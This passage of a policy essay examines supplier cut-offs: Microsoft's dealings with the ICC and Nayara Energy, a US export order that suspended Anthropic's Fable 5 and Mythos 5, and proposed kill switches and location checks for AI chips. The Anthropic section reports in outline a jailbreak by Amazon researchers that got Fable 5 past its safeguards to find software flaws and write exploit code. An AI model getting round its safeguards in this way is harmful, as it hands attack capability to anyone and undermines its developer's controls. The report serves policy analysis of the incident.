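It is unclear whether Microsoft still serves the court. In *Microsoft ends cooperation with ICC*, Aliyeva repeats a report by the Russian state news agency TASS. In that report, Gert-Jan Alexander Knops, a defence lawyer at the court, said Microsoft had ended the relationship while Washington was still preparing the sanctions. Neither Microsoft nor the court seems to have confirmed this. If Knops is right, Microsoft stopped earlier than the law required and gave up business that General License 14 would have let it keep.

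### Nayara Energy

Nayara Energy runs a refinery at Vadinar in western India that can process 400,000 barrels of oil a day. The company has about 8% of India's refining capacity and 7% of its filling stations, according to S&P Global. Rosneft, the Russian state oil company, owns 49% of Nayara. On 18 July 2025 the EU sanctioned Nayara in a new package of measures against Russia. Neither India nor the United States had imposed such sanctions.

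Microsoft nevertheless suspended its services. Outlook Business' *Microsoft suspends Nayara's digital tool access after EU sanctions* reports that Nayara's employees lost their email, their collaboration tools and the data they kept in Microsoft's cloud, and that the company had no advance warning. Nayara said it had paid for all the licences in full. The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of* dates the cut-off to Monday 28 July, ten days after the sanctions, but it may have come somewhat earlier, because the Delhi High Court formally notified Microsoft of Nayara's petition that same day.

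Nayara petitioned for an interim injunction, a temporary order to restore the services while the court considered the case. It argued that Microsoft had acted on its own reading of European rules, which had no force under Indian or American law (Bizz Buzz's *Microsoft restores services to Nayara Energy amid EU sanctions*). Microsoft restored the services by 30 July, just before the hearing. It evidently still thought the EU had some say in whether it could serve a refinery in Gujarat, because it said it was in "ongoing discussions with the European Union towards service continuity" (Lokmat Times' *Microsoft restores services to Russian oil firm Nayara Energy after court case*, 2025).

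EU sanctions don't apply to a purely Indian transaction, but they do apply to Microsoft's business in Europe, and a cloud company may find it hard to separate the two. For example, an engineer in Dublin might maintain the service, or a backup might be stored in Frankfurt. Microsoft does not seem to have explained its legal reasoning publicly, so outsiders can't tell whether it had a legal obligation or was only being cautious. Its quick reversal suggests caution, unless the EU gave it some private assurance.

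Microsoft backed down before the hearing on Nayara's petition, so the court did not need to decide whether a supplier in India may apply European sanctions to an Indian customer. Another company in Nayara's position could cite the outcome, but probably could not cite a ruling on that question. WorldECR's *Indian court rules for sanctioned refiner in Microsoft services dispute* (2025) nevertheless makes the outcome sound like a legal victory, and Nayara itself said that the court had disposed of the petition in its favour.

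It is also hard to say how much harm the cut-off did. Nayara described the suspended services as critical when it was asking for an injunction, but reported "no disruption to business continuity" after it got them back. It had reason to stress the damage to a judge and play it down to its customers. Nayara reduced output at the refinery that month, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes this to a lack of storage for its fuel and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts because of the sanctions.

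### The order to Anthropic

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same AI model. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards, especially against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations to find and fix weaknesses in their own software.

At 5:21 pm Washington time that Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the US government with an order. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company had to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, abroad or in the United States, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

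The order allowed Americans to keep using both models, though people often describe it as an order to shut them down. Anthropic disabled the models for everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). An online service usually knows a customer's email address, payment card and approximate location, but none of these establishes whether a customer in Texas is a French or American citizen.

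Many customers used the models through the cloud services of Amazon, Google or Microsoft rather than directly from Anthropic. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, said late that Friday that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). A European company that had rented the model from an Amazon data centre in Europe therefore lost access too. Buying through a bigger supplier or from a nearby data centre didn't protect customers from an order to the model's developer.

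The damage was limited because all of Anthropic's other models stayed available, including the strongest of them, Claude Opus 4.8, and because nobody could have built much on a model that was three days old. A company that had chosen to stay on Opus 4.8 would have noticed nothing, but some customers' software switches to the newest model automatically. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that these customers were especially exposed, and told companies to search their systems for anything that still called the suspended models.

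### How strong was the security case?

The government gave Anthropic no details of its concern in the letter. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, and it later identified the source as a report by Amazon researchers. They had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and get the model to point out weaknesses in software. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit one.

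Anthropic thought this far too little to justify recalling a product. It said the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws, which defenders do every day. When Anthropic repeated the work with other models, several weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If those results are right, keeping Fable 5 from foreigners denied them nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a great deal of money at stake, having filed confidentially for a stock market listing only weeks before.

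The government had a stronger case than Anthropic's account of the jailbreak suggests. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software weaknesses than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. In April it withheld an earlier Mythos model from the public because of that danger. Fable 5 is Mythos 5 with safeguards around it, so a sufficiently broad jailbreak would give those abilities to anyone with an account. Researchers had partly bypassed the safeguards within three days, and Anthropic admits that nobody can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. Officials who had just seen a narrow jailbreak couldn't know whether a broader one would soon follow. Banks and other companies run old, interconnected systems that they can't repair overnight, and a pause of a few weeks does less harm than a successful attack on them. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's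 chief information officer, was blunter, writing that some things were more important than "revenue cycles, clickbait, and pre-IPO valuation".

This is a reasonable case for acting quickly, but a weaker one for the order the government wrote. A jailbreak works for anyone who knows it, so a ban on foreigners would have left the models open to American criminals while excluding British bank security teams. Anthropic's decision to disable both models for everyone addressed the stated danger better than the order did, but it also took Mythos 5 away from defenders who were using it to repair software. A temporary limit on cybersecurity tasks, or on new accounts, might have addressed much of the concern, but there is no public sign that officials considered either before sending the letter.

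### The legal basis

The government has not published the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) concluded that the order most likely rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department's main law for controlling goods with both civilian and military uses. The act lets the department send a company a private "is-informed" letter saying that it needs a licence for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has sent these letters fairly regularly to American makers of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about particular customers in China.

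The letter that ended the affair supports this reading. In it, Lutnick told Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required" to export the models, and mentioned "deemed exports", as quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Under American law, giving a foreigner in the United States access to controlled technology can count as exporting it to that person's country, so an export rule could apply to a foreign employee in San Francisco.

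Just Security found the method familiar but the breadth unprecedented. Earlier letters had named certain buyers, while this one covered every foreigner in the world, for products that had faced no export restrictions the day before. Greenberg Traurig knew of no earlier case in which the United States had used export controls against a particular advanced AI model. If the department did rely on its power over weapons of mass destruction, it would also have had to connect such weapons with a technique for finding software bugs, and the link is not obvious. It is also unclear whether letting a foreigner use a hosted model counts as exporting it, since the user receives answers while the model stays on the supplier's computers. No court seems to have considered that question, because Anthropic complied and then negotiated.

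Some people also suspected that the government was singling Anthropic out, Just Security noted, because earlier in 2026 the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had declared it a supply-chain risk. Just Security added that the Commerce Department could end the speculation by publishing its reasons. Later that month, however, the government asked OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to partners the government had approved (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). That makes a purely personal feud less likely, although OpenAI got a request before a general release and Anthropic got an order after one.

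Two days before the order, Anthropic had called for the government to have the power to block models that posed unacceptable risks. It objected to the order on the grounds that such a decision should follow a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

### How access returned

Anthropic restored access to its models by negotiating. Tom Brown, a co-founder, met Lutnick and other officials, while the chief executive, Dario Amodei, stayed in the background to reduce friction, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", a small group of American cyber defenders and infrastructure companies. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned on Anthropic's own services the next day, 19 days after the cut-off, and the company promised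 to restore it on the three big cloud platforms as quickly as possible.

Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was unclear what Anthropic had changed to satisfy the department, particularly on access by foreigners. Anthropic has partly explained the changes. It says it trained a new filter that blocks the technique from Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless requests from programmers. It also promised the government earlier access to future models for testing, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research. Dean Ball, a former White House official, had predicted on the day of the order that users would have to prove their citizenship, but Anthropic announced no nationality check, and Fable 5 came back to users worldwide.

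The filter addressed the stated concern. Anthropic's other promises went well beyond one jailbreak, and it made them while the government controlled whether it could sell its best product. The company says the promises partly continue work it was already doing, which is plausible because it had let government testers examine its models for nearly two years. Still, a supplier in that position cannot easily refuse, and Anthropic's customers had no part in the talks.

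### What allied governments did

Allied governments seem to have said very little in public about the June order, although on its face it applied to their own officials as foreign nationals. These included the British staff of the British government's AI Security Institute, which had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the release. Mythos 5 partly returned on 26 June, first to American organisations, and on 30 June Anthropic was still working with the American government on access for partners abroad.

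Governments may have stayed silent because the affair was over in less than three weeks and older models kept working. Axios reported that American allies were also worried about AI-assisted cyberattacks, so some may have had sympathy for the order. Some may also have preferred to complain privately. In public, the debate took the form of new plans for European technology, which Adshead (2026), in *Data dive*, linked to the American "kill switch". The order can't have caused all of those plans, because laws and industrial programmes take longer than three weeks to prepare.

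The sanctions on the ICC met much more open resistance. Canada, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom jointly declared their strong disagreement in October. The Dutch government discussed with the European Commission whether to use the EU's blocking statute, which can forbid European companies from complying with certain foreign sanctions. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, called using the statute the "nuclear option". It would give the court's cloud services only limited protection, because American companies would still have to obey American law at home.

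### How the cases compare

| | Karim Khan's email | Nayara Energy | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gave the order | US government, through sanctions | EU, through sanctions | US Commerce Department |
| Warning | Microsoft contacted the court in February 2025; date of the disconnection not public | Ten days at most after the sanctions; none from Microsoft, according to press reports | None for customers |
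| Scope | One official's account | One company's email, tools and cloud data | Two models, for every customer in the world |
| Appeal | Petition to the US Treasury | Delhi High Court | None evident for customers; Anthropic negotiated |
| Duration | No known restoration | Days | 19 days until Fable 5 returned |

The supplier with the least time complied most broadly. Microsoft had weeks or months to discuss Khan with the court, and one man lost his account, whereas Anthropic had only a Friday evening. With a month's notice, Anthropic could perhaps have checked passports, or at least kept serving American companies that could vouch for their staff, though that would have done little for customers abroad.

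Anthropic cut off too many people for a technical reason, as it couldn't separate those it was allowed to serve from the rest. Elsewhere, suppliers more often cut off too many customers out of fear. A supplier that cuts off someone it could lawfully have served loses a customer and perhaps some goodwill, but if it keeps serving someone it should have cut off, its managers may face prosecution. Cautious legal departments therefore tend to stop too much, especially when the rules are vague. Zoé Paris of the Coalition for the International Criminal Court, a network of campaign groups, said that her organisation asks itself daily what "material support" and "providing services" mean. In December 2025, Dutch ministers told parliament that the government was talking to the ICC's suppliers to prevent such overcompliance.

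Overcompliance can also spread to companies that the order doesn't address. In August 2026 the United States designated Autistici/Inventati, an Italian collective that hosted websites and email for activists, as a terrorist organisation, though Italy had not. The collective lost its PayPal account and its internet domain, and an Italian bank, Banca Etica, closed its account, according to Cybernews. The collective shut down within days because it feared legal and financial trouble for the people around it. Even a bank outside the United States has reason to avoid customers on an American list if it needs dollars or American partners.

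Some customers had a much better chance than others of getting a decision reversed. Khan can petition the US Treasury to take him off the list, but the officials who consider such petitions work for the government that put him there. Anthropic's customers had no copy of the order, which was not addressed to them, so it is hard to see what they could have challenged. Nayara was in the strongest position because it had a contract with Microsoft's Indian subsidiary, which an Indian court could order to restore the service, and India did not recognise the sanctions. Microsoft then faced legal risk in two jurisdictions, and it restored the account before a court ruled.

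## Which of these routes exist for AI chips

Microsoft could cut Nayara off, and later restore its access, because Nayara's email and files were on Microsoft's own computers. A company that rents AI chips can be cut off in the same way, because its work runs on the provider's computers. A company that buys the chips has them in its own racks, and there is no known way to stop them from outside, so its suppliers can only refuse to support them.

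The Chip Security Act, which Congress may pass this month, would require checks on the location of exported chips, but not a way to disable them remotely. Chips that stop working without a valid permit exist only as designs.

| Route | Does it exist for AI chips now? | Pending US legislation |
|---|---|---|
| Remote lock | No known example | None requires it |
| Location lock | No known example, though Nvidia can estimate where some chips are | The Chip Security Act would require checks, but no lock |
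| Expiring licence | In one Nvidia software product; only a design for the chips themselves | A congressman plans a bill for 2027 |
| Support withdrawal | Yes | None known for AI chips |
| Service cut-off | Yes, for rented chips | The AI Overwatch Act would restrict Chinese companies' use of chips abroad |

### Remote lock: what Nvidia's monitoring software can do

Nvidia's closest known link to the chips it has sold is Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service it announced in December 2025 and released to all customers in May 2026. The customer installs a small program on each server to report power use, temperature, errors and workload. An operator with data centres in several countries can then see all its chips on one dashboard and get an alert when one overheats.

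Ordinary telemetry is easy to fake. An operator who had sold 1,000 chips to a smuggler could alter the monitoring agent to keep reporting them as healthy. Nvidia's newer chips make this harder by signing their own reports, because a server without the chips can't produce a valid signature. According to Nvidia, the chip measures its firmware and settings and signs the result with credentials stored on the chip. A separate Nvidia service then checks the signature, compares the measurements with the values on file for that firmware, and returns a pass or a fail.

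The signed check works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Older Hopper chips, such as the H100 and H200, send telemetry without it. A valid signature shows only that the chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its firmware, so locating the chip requires another method.

Fleet Intelligence apparently cannot disable GPUs or change their behaviour remotely, as Jacobs reported in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*. Nvidia describes the agent as read-only, and customers can check this because Nvidia has published the agent's source code. When it announced the tool, Nvidia also repeated that its GPUs contain no kill switches.

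The firmware is harder to check. Its source code is not public, and the chips accept only firmware that Nvidia has signed. If a lock could be added to chips already sold, Nvidia would therefore have to add it through an update. Customers would have to install the update, and those who expected a lock could refuse.

In 2021 Nvidia sold a gaming card, the RTX 3060, with a limiter that roughly halved its speed at mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum, so that miners would leave more cards for gamers. The limiter relied on checks between the driver, the firmware and the chip. A few weeks later, Nvidia accidentally released a test driver that removed the limit for some users. Nvidia had announced the limit before the sale and nobody triggered it from outside, so it was not a remote lock. But it shows that Nvidia can restrict one kind of work on a chip, and that a single mistaken release can undo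 the restriction.

### Location lock: finding a chip without stopping it

The Japanese machine tools described earlier have sensors that detect when someone moves them. Nvidia says its GPUs contain no tracking hardware, and a satellite receiver would work badly inside a data centre. The usual proposal for locating a chip is to measure how long it takes to respond to a message.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. The message has to go there and back, so an answer that arrives after *t* milliseconds can't have come from more than 100 × *t* kilometres away. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a version that uses "landmark servers", trusted computers at known locations. Suppose a landmark server in Kuala Lumpur sends a message to a chip that is meant to be in Malaysia, and the chip returns a signed answer.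 If the answer arrives within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. An answer from Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away in southern China, would take at least 25 milliseconds. A smuggler who used a computer in Malaysia to relay the messages to China would only add to the delay.

A slow answer is much weaker evidence of where a chip is, because a busy network or an indirect cable route can also delay an answer from a chip that is still in Malaysia. The method can therefore confirm that a chip is near a server, but not that it has left the country. If a slow answer stopped the chip automatically, honest customers with bad connections would lose the use of their chips too.

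Fleet Intelligence estimates a GPU's location from the communication delay between it and Nvidia's servers. According to PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, which cites Reuters, this is about as accurate as guessing a computer's location from its internet address. That is usually enough to identify the country, but it is less reliable near a border. Hanoi, for example, is much closer to the Chinese city of Nanning than to Ho Chi Minh City.

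The tool was voluntary at first, so it was unlikely to catch smugglers, who could decline to install it. In November 2026 Nvidia began requiring some customers to use it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that cloud companies in the region had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, which gives them preferred access to its chips. Under the wider requirement of 30 November, specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States are to use the tool to show Commerce Department auditors which chips they have and where. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reported that Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery.

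Nvidia said the tool covered more than 100,000 GPUs. TecnoAndroid noted that Nvidia didn't say when the requirement would start or exactly how it would verify locations during audits. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that Nvidia disclosed no penalties for companies that don't comply. The obvious penalty would be to stop selling them chips, but the chips they already had would keep running.

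### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act would require some form of checking for exported AI chips. Negotiators have not yet published the final text, but Bill Huizenga, the bill's Republican sponsor in the House, offered a detailed version on 28 June 2026 as an amendment to the defence bill. The U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would give the Commerce Department one year to require a "chip security mechanism" for every AI chip exported for use in data centres. The mechanism would have to make it possible to verify reliably whether someone had illegally diverted the chip to a country such as China.

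The term covers much more than technology inside the chip. Inspectors could visit the data centre and count the chips, or an American company that keeps control of the chips could vouch for them. A landmark server could measure the delay, as in the Malaysian example. The amendment doesn't direct the department to demand physical changes to the chips for location checks, and it exempts chips used in the United States. The department could waive the rules if they put American chipmakers at an undue disadvantage, but only after finding that its other export powers weren't enough to deal with the foreign competition.

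Both sides of the debate cite the amendment's clause on disabling chips, which provides that nothing in the act may be construed to direct the department to require mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, concludes in *The Chip Security Act* that the act "explicitly forbids" kill switches.

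That reading is too strong. The clause means only that the act does not order the department to require a kill switch, and it does not prohibit the department from requiring one. Another clause leaves the department's other export-control powers intact, so the department could try to make a kill switch a condition of an export licence. The department would also have to study better mechanisms within two years, including any method it considered appropriate for preventing unauthorised use, which is broad enough to include disabling. Still, officials who wanted to require a kill switch under this act would have to explain to a court why Congress specifically mentioned kill switches in this clause.

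The first version, the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act*, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, went further. It explicitly ordered a study of ways "to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. If the department then found additional mechanisms appropriate, it had to require them. That could have led to a disabling requirement without another vote in Congress, and the bill had no clause about kill switches. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* was among the early objections. The June 2026 amendment removes the explicit study of disabling and allows the department to require better mechanisms but doesn't oblige it to.

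Neither text requires a way to disable chips. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review, also notes that the act would help locate diverted chips but not disable them.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0 on 26 March 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*), and the Senate included it in its version of the defence bill (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). Eastland's sources said the three chip bills changed little in the final negotiations, but until the text appears, nobody outside the negotiations can be sure that the clause on kill switches survived.

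If the June deadlines survived too and the act becomes law this month, the first requirement would be due in December 2027. The department would have until December 2028 to study better mechanisms, and could take until the end of 2030 to require them. Rehman (2026), a blogger with no legal training, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that this is far too slow. He also points out that the act allows "periodic" inspections, so a cheat who knows the date could move the incriminating chips beforehand. Nuclear inspectors make unannounced visits for this reason.

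In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements for location checks new, unproven and potentially unworkable. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had assured him privately, but never in writing, that the company could meet the requirements. Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. Its announcement on 30 November weakens the industry's objection, at least for checks that only have to identify the country a chip is in.

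### Expiring licences: one in use, others on paper

Nvidia already uses an expiring licence in its virtual GPU software, which lets several virtual computers share one chip. Each virtual computer borrows a licence from a licence server, usually for a day at a time. Without a licence, it works normally for about 20 minutes, then slows down and loses functions. But customers can run the licence server in their own building. A company that doesn't need to share chips this way can also use the ordinary driver, which needs no such licence.

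Designs for expiring licences on AI chips aim to leave the owner no such alternative. In the version that O'Gara and colleagues describe, a permit unlocks a set amount of work, such as a number of calculations or memory transfers. The exchange would go roughly like this:

1. The chip generates a random number that it will use only once.
2. The owner sends this number to the licensing authority, over the internet or on a storage device.
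3. If the authority approves, it signs the number with a secret key. The signed number is the permit.
4. The chip checks the signature with a matching public key, which can verify permits but can't create them.
5. If the signature is valid, the chip adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
6. The chip subtracts from the allowance as it works. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip stops or slows down until it gets another permit.

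The random number prevents the owner from using the same permit twice, because an old permit doesn't match the chip's new number.

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) argues that a firmware update could add an expiring licence to existing AI chips, possibly within a year. The chips would have to reject firmware that the manufacturer hasn't signed, prevent the owner from going back to an older version, and store the licence's remaining allowance in protected memory. These security features are fairly common. A firmware update is the fastest route to an expiring licence, and the only one that could apply to chips customers already have. But a smuggler would have no reason to install it, so it would work better on new chips, if the manufacturer installed it before delivery.

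An attacker with good laboratory equipment might also bypass a single check in the firmware. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) therefore proposes building thousands of small "security blocks" into each new chip. Each block would check permits independently and, without a valid one, stop performing a small but essential function, such as addition or data routing. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the calculations they control. A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an H100.

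The blocks act as a dead man's switch, which stops a machine unless someone keeps renewing permission. Petrie chose this because an "off" command can't reliably reach a chip that is disconnected, shielded and in an unknown place. The allowance also returns to zero whenever the chip loses power, so a data centre would need new permits for all its chips after a blackout.

A system like this could also stop honest users by accident. Petrie discusses three failures outside the chip.

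| What goes wrong | Consequence | Safeguards that Petrie proposes |
|---|---|---|
| The authority loses its secret keys | Nobody can issue permits, so the chips stop for good | Encrypted backups in several places |
| A thief steals the keys | The thief can issue unlimited permits | Several independent parties have to sign together; separate keys for different batches of chips |
| The network fails | The chips can't receive new permits | Permits that last for days; satellite links or storage devices carried by hand |

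Some of these safeguards work against each other. Every backup of a key is another copy to steal. Longer permits give a customer time to repair a broken connection, but they give a smuggler more days of computing. If all the parties have to sign a permit, any one of them can stop the chips by refusing. Requiring only three of five signatures would prevent that, but three dishonest parties could then unlock every chip.

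Petrie doesn't settle who should issue the permits, but suggests national regulators or the members of an international agreement. This is probably the most important question for the buyer, because the issuer would hold the kill switch.

No chipmaker is known to have built these blocks into an AI chip. Designing a new chip takes years, and replacing the older ones takes longer. Petrie admits that the blocks would complicate chip design and that a fault in one could stop a legitimate user's chip. Data centres that keep their chips off the internet for security might also object to sending out the roughly 10 kilobytes of random numbers, because spies could use the same channel to leak secrets.

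Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* reported in May 2025 that Foster wanted to prevent chips from starting without the proper export licence. The Chip Security Act doesn't include such a requirement, but according to Infobae he plans to propose one next year, in a bill that would make each advanced chip verify its licence before it connects. No such bill exists yet, so its text could still change.

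### Support withdrawal and service cut-off: what suppliers can do today

Nvidia can refuse new drivers, firmware updates, licensed software and replacement parts to someone who already owns its chips. Chips need far less upkeep than ASML's machines, so most of these refusals would harm the owner only gradually.

The owner could keep using old drivers, like Nvidia's customers in Russia, until new software or a security flaw made an update necessary. Nvidia publishes its drivers for anyone to download, so it would be hard to keep them from one customer for long. Firmware is similar, except that owners can't write their own fixes, because the chips accept only firmware that Nvidia has signed. Nvidia also sells AI software by subscription, but many developers use free tools such as PyTorch instead. These tools depend on Nvidia's free software libraries, which keep working once installed.

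Replacement parts are harder to do without. Customers usually get them through the company that built the server, such as Dell or Supermicro, so these companies would also have to refuse to supply them. The owner could still buy parts on the grey market or take working ones from broken servers.

A customer can also unintentionally make its chips dependent on one of Nvidia's services. Some operators handle sensitive data, such as medical records, and load it only after Nvidia's service has confirmed that the chip is genuine. If Nvidia stopped providing this service, the chips would still work, but these operators could not load the data until they changed their settings or found another way to verify the chips. This would be a service cut-off for chips the customer owns, but it would affect only customers who have set up their systems this way.

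Cutting off a customer who rents chips needs no new technology. The provider closes the account and can rent the same chips to another customer an hour later. A provider could act as fast as Anthropic did after the American order in June. Congress may soon make such cut-offs more common. Eastland reported that leaders have attached the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act to the defence bill, and that the AI Overwatch Act includes provisions to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips in data centres abroad. Nvidia has said that it will apply the Commerce Department's existing rules on remote access worldwide.

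### An example: 10,000 chips

To compare the routes, suppose that a customer has 10,000 AI chips and that a switch holder decides to stop them. How many would still be running after a day, a month, a year and four years? The answers depend on these assumptions:

- One chip in five (2,000) has no outside connection and never gets one.
- Nobody manages to bypass a lock, and the switch holder never relents.
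- The location lock checks chips over the network and stops those in a forbidden country. It can't check chips without a connection, which keep running.
- Permits under the expiring licence last seven days, and one seventh of them run out each day. Someone delivers permits by hand to the chips without a connection.
- Hardware failures count only under support withdrawal. Under the other routes, the owner replaces any chip that breaks.

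If a seller withdraws support for 10,000 chips, the number still working after *t* years is N(t) = 10,000 × e^(−λt), where λ is the failure rate per year. In 2024, Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100 GPUs and reported 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs and 72 from their memory in 54 days. The GPUs ran for a total of 16,384 × 54 / 365 ≈ 2,424 GPU-years, so λ = 220 / 2,424 ≈ 0.09, and about 9% of chips would fail in a year.

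| Route | After a day | After a month | After a year | After four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote lock | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Location lock, chips stay where they are | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Location lock, chips moved to a forbidden country | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Expiring licence | 86% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Support withdrawal | 99.98% | 99% | 91% | 70% |
| Service cut-off, rented chips | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

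Only the last two rows describe something a supplier can do today. A customer who rents chips loses access to all of them on the first day, while one who owns them would still have about 9,140 after a year and 6,980 after four.

The 20% under a remote lock comes entirely from the assumption about disconnected chips. If the customer had disconnected all 10,000 in time, the command would stop none of them. Disconnecting doesn't help against an expiring licence, because the authority can also refuse to issue permits for delivery by hand. The length of the permits matters much more there, and with 90-day permits two thirds of the chips would still be running after a month. With Petrie's security blocks, however, a blackout on the first day would stop all the chips at once, because they would restart with no allowance.

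The failure rate is also uncertain. Meta counted interruptions, and some of the GPUs probably worked again after a restart, so 9% may be too high. But it may be too low over four years, because the formula uses a constant rate and chips may fail more often as they age. At half the rate, 84% of the chips would survive four years, and at double the rate, 49% would.

A failed chip can also make the working chips in its server less useful. AI servers typically hold eight GPUs, so the 10,000 chips would fill 1,250 servers. After a year, only about 610 servers would still have all eight GPUs working (1,250 × e^(−8 × 0.09)). The customer would have to move chips between servers to make full use of those that still worked.

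Over four years, a customer who could buy no new chips would fall behind more because others kept buying them than because its own chips failed. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every 10 months, which would mean about 28-fold growth in four years. The customer's share of that total would shrink to about a twenty-eighth of its original size even if none of its chips failed, and to about a fortieth with the failures.

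## Does the argument from precedent hold

No supplier is known to have disabled an AI chip in a customer's rack, so people who argue about kill switches in chips must reason from other products. Some point to devices that companies already lock, and conclude that a lock could keep AI chips from prohibited users. Others point to customers who lost their email or software when politics changed, and conclude that buyers would refuse a chip with a lock. One can also argue that a switch would change little, since suppliers and governments can already hurt buyers of AI chips without one.

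The arguments are easier to test as lists of premises. The argument for chip switches runs:

1. Remote disabling has stopped people from misusing products.
2. Customers kept buying products that somebody else could disable.
3. AI chips resemble those products in the ways that matter.
4. So a switch in AI chips can enforce export controls.

The argument against them runs:

5. Suppliers have cut off customers when politics changed.
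6. A built-in switch would make such cut-offs faster and wider.
7. So buyers will avoid chips that have one.

The argument that a switch would be redundant runs:

8. Buyers of AI chips already depend on their suppliers.
9. Governments can turn that dependence into pressure.
10. So a switch would add little leverage for them and little new danger for buyers.

### Who holds them

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank that also wants to limit ASML's maintenance in China, argues for switches. The paper's precedents are iPhones that block unauthorised apps, Google's remote checks that the chips in its data centres haven't been compromised, and security hardware that stops cheating in video games. It also notes that some companies already sell hardware with an operating licence. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes that governments require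 new AI chips to work only if they securely prove their location.

Nvidia is the most prominent opponent of kill switches. Its security chief, David Reber, wrote that they would "fracture trust in U.S. technology", and compared them to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. Kellerman, in *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, objects that tracking and disabling chips would mean "an enormous transfer of power to one actor: America". Doctorow's warning about tractors, repeated in Pluralistic's *About those kill-switched Ukrainian tractors*, is a more general version of the same worry.

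Nobody seems to have made the whole redundancy argument about AI chips. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman have made much of the same argument about the F-35. In an article for Wired that Kellerman quotes, a former American defence official describes the support the jet depends on as a "kill chain" under American control.

### A thief is unlike a paying customer

The harvesters from Melitopol are the clearest case of a remote lock stopping misuse, although the evidence for the lock is thin. The iPhone is in some ways a better precedent, because its restrictions work every day on a huge number of devices that people have bought. But most owners never try to bypass them, and determined users have repeatedly succeeded.

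When soldiers steal tractors from a dealer's yard, the dealer knows at once and wants others to know. Chip smuggling, by contrast, usually begins with an ordinary sale. A company in Malaysia might pay full price for 100 servers and quietly send them on to China. The seller has been paid, and neither the smuggler nor the final user has any reason to report a problem. Whoever controls the kill switch must therefore first discover that the chips are in the wrong place, and the tractor case provides no evidence of how well anyone can do that.

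Mistakes also matter more with AI chips. Locking a stolen tractor harms only the thief, but wrongly locking an honest cloud company's servers would also stop the work of every customer who rents them. Deye's inverters and Japan's machine tools are closer precedents than the tractors because their locks affect owners who bought the product. The machine tools are the closest, since their locks exist to enforce export controls, but nobody knows how well the locks work.

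### Did customers accept the locks?

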